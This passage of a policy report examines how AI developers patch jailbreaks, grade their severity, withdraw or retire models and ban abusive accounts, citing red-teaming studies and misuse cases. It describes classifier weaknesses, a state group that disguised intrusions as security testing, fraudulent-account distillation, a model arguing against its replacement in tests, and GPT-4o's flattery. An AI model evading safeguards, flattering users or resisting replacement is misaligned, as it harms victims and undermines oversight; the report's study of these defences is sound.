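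Anthropic shrank such a margin in August 2026, when it changed its biology classifier. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

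That update came on 7 August, almost two months after launch. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results. This suggests that a developer can impose a crude block quickly but needs longer to learn which requests it can safely allow. A patch made in a hurry is likely to block safe requests too.

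### Grading a jailbreak

A developer with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
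- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example, if no fix will be available soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that are not yet fixed.

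One of the draft's examples imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Today the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and scores 0 for capability gain. Under the draft's rules, a 0 on that axis ends the calculation, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad or easy it is. The draft rates the same discovery in December 2021 as more severe because it assumes no other tool could have found the flaw then.

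The Amazon technique would probably also be CJS-0 under this rule, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same tasks. Anthropic therefore built its best-known patch for a jailbreak that its own scale would place at the bottom. The company has an obvious interest in that low rating, because it drafted the scale just after a government order forced its model offline. The rule is still reasonable, because a jailbreak matters for security only if it lets someone do harm they could not otherwise do. It is harder to decide who should measure how much a jailbreak adds, and which alternatives they should compare it with.

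The industry has begun to standardise such ratings. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of a framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework has four similar components, each scored from 0 to 3, and also gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum stresses that a 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

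For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Such a severity scale would also help a government tell a minor bypass from an emergency before acting.

### Does a patch also stop variants?

A patch that stopped only exact copies of an attack would be nearly useless, because the attacker could change a few words and try again. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far a patch generalises. They gave the defence as little as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. They then attacked again, both with new requests that used the same strategies and with variants the defence had not seen. They also measured how often the patched systems refused harmless questions that people had asked ChatGPT.

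All five defences in the experiment used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy. The best defence retrained a classifier that examines incoming requests. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of repeat attacks by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged across three models. It refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had the full set of imitations.

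Another defence had a language model write text filters, which block requests that match certain patterns of characters. These filters also worked well against repeats of the reported attacks, but their performance dropped much more on variants than the retrained classifier's did. The classifier had learned more of what the variants had in common.

The experiment was easier for the defenders than a real attack would be. The researchers chose the variants in advance, but a real attacker can study the patched system and keep adjusting. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a system adapts may be able to exploit the method itself. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak from its output afterwards, which depends on the log searches described above.

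Sharma and colleagues tested a defence against attackers who could keep adjusting their methods. They invited 405 participants to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

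Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless queries and cost a lot to run. The researchers therefore built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

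A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that this type of defence was weaker than the first result had suggested. Testers attacking a system with the same design found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the usual detail. Four of them got answers to all eight. This system was set to refuse fewer harmless requests than the prototype, which probably explains part of the difference. But the result also shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

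The old design used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so the answer classifier could not use the request to interpret the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only passes exchanges on and never blocks them. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that adds almost no compute.

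| Design | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost compared with the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | About two-thirds |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | The same |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some | Less than a fifth |
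| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | Lowest rate of the four | None | About one-fortieth |

The improvement is probably real but hard to measure. At the old design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only two with the exchange classifier could be luck. The exchange classifier and the first two-stage system together produced seven, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The counts of universal jailbreaks are less comparable because the paper uses different thresholds. For the older designs, it counts attacks that extracted half the detail of an unguarded model. For both two-stage designs, it reports that no attack in the programme extracted a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve.

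The gain for ordinary users is clearer. The final system flagged about 500 requests per million in real traffic, whereas its predecessor had added about 3,800 refusals per million. These figures come from classifiers for weapons of mass destruction and do not apply to Fable 5, which was deliberately given a much larger safety margin to block more.

The outside experts who broke the first two-stage system needed substantial effort and automated tools, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A state or a well-funded group could use the same means. Over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, although the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that testers still found narrower ones.

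### How hard are universal jailbreaks to find?

All of the researchers on the two classifier papers had a connection with Anthropic or its testing programme, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides independent results. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. For biological misuse, however, an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one in a newer model as in a model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

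The comparison involves only two models and one kind of misuse, so it does not establish a general trend. Results also vary between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's findings, the speaker said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He attributed the improvements mainly to the effort and money developers put into safeguards, rather than to the models becoming more capable. If he is right, a hosted model will be hard to jailbreak only if its developer keeps investing in safeguards, however advanced the model is.

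Attack methods also improve. According to CNAS, the institute developed a more powerful way of attacking closed models in February 2026, a month after the final classifier results. Cunningham and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about the attacks in use at the time, and developers have to repeat such tests as methods change.

A few hours of expert work will not deter a serious attacker by itself. It becomes a larger obstacle if the developer notices and patches each jailbreak, because the attacker then has to look for a new one. How much this helps depends on how long a jailbreak remains usable, which none of these studies measured on a live service.

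### Is this like patching software?

Security researchers often compare jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities. The software industry rates the severity of those vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that AI companies need a similar system because they will never fully solve jailbreaking and must decide what to fix first.

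The comparison with software security is useful for organising the work, since bug bounties, severity ratings and private reporting to the developer all come from that field. Hosted models also have an advantage over most software in delivering a fix. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack customers who have not installed it. The developer of a hosted model changes the classifier for everyone, so no customers are left without the fix.

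The comparison works less well for the fix itself. A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code, and once engineers correct them, the same attack fails every time. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model or classifier learned from huge numbers of examples, so there is no single line to correct. Retraining makes the attack less likely to succeed, so the result is a figure such as "over 99%". Retraining also affects legitimate users in a way that most software patches do not, because the classifier has to distinguish between requests that may look almost identical.

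Anthropic accepts this difference. It says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and adds in a footnote to the same announcement that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched". This admission carries some weight because it goes against the commercial interest of a company that sells hosted models partly on the strength of their safeguards.

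Some failures of AI safeguards, though, are ordinary software flaws that engineers can remove completely. During the test of the first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received a report that appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful content, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, afterward.

Closing a whole class of jailbreaks is harder than closing one technique. The new Fable 5 classifier closed one technique, while the move to an exchange classifier addressed a class by giving the defence information that many different attacks had relied on it lacking. But even that redesign only reduced the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks. Blocking the entire subject, as Anthropic did at first with biology, is a more reliable way to close a class, but it also blocks legitimate questions.

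### When a patch comes too late

A patch, like a rollback, cannot recall answers that a user already has. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid patching suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, or in which each success does little damage. Patching also works better if attackers first test a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, because the developer may notice before the attackers try anything dangerous. They consider rapid patching inadequate on its own where a single answer can directly cause great harm.

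Sharma and colleagues put weapons development by non-experts in the more favourable group. A person without training would need detailed, correct advice on many steps and could not easily tell when the model was wrong. The researchers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and the developer has more conversations in which to notice the attempt. An expert missing just one step would need far fewer answers.

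Cyberattacks may leave less time to patch a jailbreak, because one answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could be enough for a skilled attacker to begin. Anthropic says the draft severity scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output of that kind, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

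## Can a whole model be taken offline or retired?

If a developer cannot patch a model quickly enough, it can stop serving the model to anyone. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them, because of a US government order. Developers also routinely take models offline when newer ones replace them, although users of a popular model can pressure a company into bringing it back, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

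### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving access to the two models to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic told customers the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

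Hosting made the suspension possible because every request for Fable 5 had to go through servers that could reject it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic later had to re-enable the model on each of those services, so the suspension covered them too.

Anthropic cut off access for everyone because the order applied to foreign nationals, and with so little time it had no other sure way to exclude them all. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, including an engineer in California on a temporary visa. A nationality check at login would have left gaps too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,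 another law firm's guide, warns that such an order can also cover requests from a company's internal tools and autonomous agents, so an American firm's software might be passing on questions from foreign employees.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then restored the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because only a short list of known organisations used it.

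Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak. It reopened Fable 5 through its own apps and API on 1 July, and access through the three cloud services followed soon after.

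### The argument over the order

Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. It wrote on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen the model find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities this way. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but its tests are specific enough for others to check.

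The company also argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. The argument is strong because the UK AI Security Institute has found even universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. A government that wants to withdraw models over jailbreaks therefore needs a way to measure how much harm each jailbreak allows.

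Anthropic objected that the order came without a transparent process set out in law, but did not dispute that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Dario Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, for use when an outside assessment finds a model's risks unacceptable. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

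The government's fullest early explanation came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, as Rozenshtein relates it, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and when Anthropic refused, the government reluctantly turned to export controls. If Sacks is right, the government first sought a patch, which would have affected far fewer people. Anthropic's posts of 12 and 30 June do not mention such a request.

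Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave a different emphasis when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The two positions are compatible if officials thought no available safeguard was strong enough for a model this capable. But that objection would be much broader than concern about one jailbreak, and a new classifier would not obviously resolve it.

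Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others in the article said, in effect, that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

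The government's treatment of OpenAI complicates the political explanation, because officials were evidently worried about more than one company. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Still, OpenAI limited its release in advance and by agreement, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use. After the settlement, Trump said Amodei had "responded very responsibly" (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*).

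### How developers retire models

Most withdrawals are planned. A developer announces a date, recommends a replacement, and stops serving the old model on that date. The main reason is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves.

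Software companies that build on a hosted model often use a pinned version, a dated copy that the developer promises not to change before retiring it. Pinning protects customers from unannounced changes in behaviour, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only until the retirement date. OpenAI is due to close six pinned models on 11 December 2026, and the vendor blog Private DevOps says that requests that worked the day before will then return an error. OpenAI also stops serving a customer's fine-tuned version when it retires the underlying model. It includes shutdown dates for some models in its model list so that customers' software can check for them automatically.

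The amount of notice varies widely, even for one developer. The table draws on OpenAI notices, including *Model Release Notes* and *Deprecations*, and on GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025). The dates for the pinned GPT-5 come from Private DevOps.

| Model and service | Announced | Access ended or ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in GitHub Copilot Chat | 8 May 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 90 days |
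| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Older image models in the API | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Six months |
| Pinned GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Six months |

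In these cases, API customers got more notice than ChatGPT users, which makes sense for businesses that have to test a replacement before switching. OpenAI also gives organisations more leeway than other users within ChatGPT. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which companies and universities can keep using some older models.

Companies that resell a model can set their own dates for retiring it. GitHub, which offers several companies' models in its coding assistant Copilot, removed GPT-4o from Copilot's chat feature the day before OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT. GitHub kept using the model to complete lines of code. Microsoft also sets its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, according to Private DevOps, so a model can disappear from OpenAI's API and remain available on Azure, or the reverse. Resellers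 have this control over routine retirements, but when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, their customers lost it too.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, as each user received GPT-5. ChatGPT would automatically reopen old GPT-4o conversations in GPT-5, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). A spokesperson told VentureBeat that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task. The old models remained available through the API, so the removal mostly affected people who used ChatGPT directly.

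Many of them protested, especially on Reddit. One commenter quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. On 8 August, the day after the launch, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

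On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

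The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced it as the default and put it behind a subscription, so if the figure is a share of all users, that total includes everyone on the free plan, who couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% could be a large number of people, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

OpenAI carried out the second removal as planned. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, after which no ChatGPT plan included it. GPT-4o was still available through the API, though a user complaining on OpenAI's community forum gave its API shutdown date as 14 January 2027.

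### How free is a developer to withdraw a popular model?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, but it had no replacement that the most attached users would accept. Six months later, it had newer models closer to their tastes, and far fewer people were choosing GPT-4o. The episode suggests that popularity can considerably delay a model's withdrawal, even though users don't control the servers.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August is an imperfect test of what would happen in an emergency, because the company presented it as a way to simplify its product. If OpenAI had told users that the model was dangerous, it might not have reversed the decision. But it had already acknowledged a safety concern in a post the week before, which Willison quotes, saying that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It still brought the model back for the paying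 users who asked for it.

Users can become attached to a model that flatters them, which gives them a reason to defend it, so the pressure against withdrawing a model may be greatest where the flattery is worst. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that their campaign to save it was itself a symptom of the fault. That doesn't describe everyone who objected, since some wanted the model for fiction or had built their working habits around it.

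Withdrawal is easier before people rely on a model, as with Tay and Galactica. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Fable 5 shows that a developer can also withdraw a product with a very large audience, at least when the law requires it. Anthropic could blame the government for the disruption and promise to restore the model soon, but a company that withdrew a model because of its own doubts could do neither.

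### Keeping the weights of retired models

Retiring a model ends access to it, but the developer can restore access for as long as it keeps the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a low-cost step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

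Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users prefer an old model, and researchers can still learn from it. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when the testers left it no ethical way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to act this way if retirement does not mean deletion. Its most speculative reason was that models might have interests of their own that matter morally.

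Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company formally retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to API customers on request. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models. Its general commitment is only to preserve the weights, so users have no right to use a model after it is retired.

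Preservation could conflict with safety if a model turned out to be extremely dangerous. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should then be free to destroy the weights, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy itself out, and concludes that the company should not have promised to preserve them. Keeping the weights offline in a secure vault, much as laboratories keep smallpox samples, would reduce the danger without deleting them. Some danger would remain, so a sensible version of the commitment would allow an exception for such models.

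### Who can order a withdrawal?

The US government acted under export-control law. Kessler's bureau can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve these letters.

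Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the 12 June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but says that using the provision against every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

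It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Kessler's bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the rules, which lawmakers would hardly have needed if the power already existed.

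The best argument for the government may be that access lets foreign laboratories distil a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this is enough. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the government's position more plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, and Lutnick had restricted the models themselves without singling out any kind of answer.

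Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the case may never settle the question. Members of Congress also had doubts, and in a letter of 18 June they wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler has still made clear that the threat remains. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary route for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and he told the committee that companies which ignore it now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

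The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to order a model's withdrawal. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes Claude and GPT-5. Under Article 93(1)(c), it may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

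The Commission also has milder options. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties or reduce a risk, and it can hold a "structured dialogue" before doing so. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers adequate commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, with access through an API or to the source code, and Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. The Act is much less specific about when a risk justifies withdrawal, as Article 93 requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

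By early October 2026, two months after these powers took effect, the Commission was not publicly known to have asked any provider to withdraw a model. Its procedure would probably be slower than the American one, which took a model offline in an evening, but would give a developer more opportunity to respond to the evidence or offer a patch. A European withdrawal might also be narrower, because the Act regulates supply to the European market. A developer could comply by blocking customers located in the EU, which is imperfect but far easier than determining every customer's nationality.

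## Does banning users stop misuse?

Each ban affects few people, so a developer can ban users far more freely than it can withdraw a model. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. But developers' own case reports describe determined groups returning, sometimes within days. A ban does much more damage to people who need the model every day than to people who already have what they wanted from it.

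### How a developer decides whom to ban

Many investigations start with a blocked request or a suspicious pattern in the logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

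Some investigations start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, credits the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner with a lead on a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts in Kenya.

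Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same people, which they can link through shared payment methods, shared internet addresses and synchronised timing. One person may have many accounts. For example, someone in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so closing one would have left the other 28 open.

Staff then have to judge what the accounts were for. That was easy in Bangladesh, where the operator had named a program "fake_news_3.py". It is much harder in biology, where the same experiment may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic can sometimes avoid that judgment by banning a user on other grounds. It doesn't offer Claude in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and it banned some biology researchers for evading that restriction, which is easier to prove than a harmful purpose.

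After closing the accounts, the developer may share what it has learned with other AI companies, social networks and the authorities. Anthropic's reports list web domains, internet addresses and social media accounts so that others can search for the same people.

A banned user can appeal, but the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day, so software presumably makes most of the decisions. If 1% of those bans were mistaken, the company would have wrongly closed 114,000 accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection. Many of the closed accounts may also belong to a few large resellers, since a single network can run thousands.

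### Identity checks and missing logs

Identity checks make it harder to return after a ban, because a new identity document is harder to get than a new email address. When Anthropic sees signs that a user is reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it. In February 2026 it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

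Criminals can get around identity checks. One Russian-speaking group sent victims to a lookalike website that relayed a genuine identity check. When a victim completed the check, the group took over the verified session. Its targets included financial exchanges and online marketplaces, but the same trick could work against an AI company.

A stolen API key, which works like a password for software, avoids the check altogether because requests made with it appear to come from its owner. A French-speaking hacker used stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and mixed the requests in with the owners' normal traffic. Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish the key's owner. The developer can cancel the key instead, but this hacker had built a scanner that kept finding new ones.

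Some customers have zero data retention terms, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. These terms protect confidential material, such as medical or legal records. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but staff cannot search past conversations for patterns or reconstruct what a banned user did. Anthropic found that virologists were using Claude through a service with these terms. It concluded that offering advanced biological abilities safely requires knowing about users and their institutions, and retaining at least some data.

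### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002. Its members told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

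Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts or the date the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. Even ten days was long compared with the time the attackers needed. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy the contents and sort them by intelligence value.

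The bans could not recover that data. Claude had also created a hidden user account on the victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Those intruders no longer needed Claude to get in. Only the victims could remove them, so Anthropic's warnings to affected organisations were at least as important as the bans.

Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign, but by September 2026 it was seeing the same technique in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download free software that provides much of the structure GTG-1002 had to build.

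### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies went through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of fake accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic wrote that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place".

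Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data, before it released the model it was training. By then MiniMax had had over 13 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic counted the accounts the three companies used, but did not say how many it had closed or how long they had lasted.

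The February disclosure did not end the practice. Anthropic's September report names seven Chinese companies, including all three from February.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
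| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The February figures have no dates, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such traffic. Some of the later exchanges were questions from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's customers, which those companies secretly passed to Claude. Still, DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure, so it is unlikely that bans had shut it out.

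Alibaba prepared for bans by keeping a second pool of fraudulent accounts in reserve. When Anthropic closed the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers it collected through the accounts to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Closing the accounts could not undo that training.

Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) reacted more to safeguards than to bans. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5, but Fable's stricter safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, no developer can now withdraw anything it learned from those answers.

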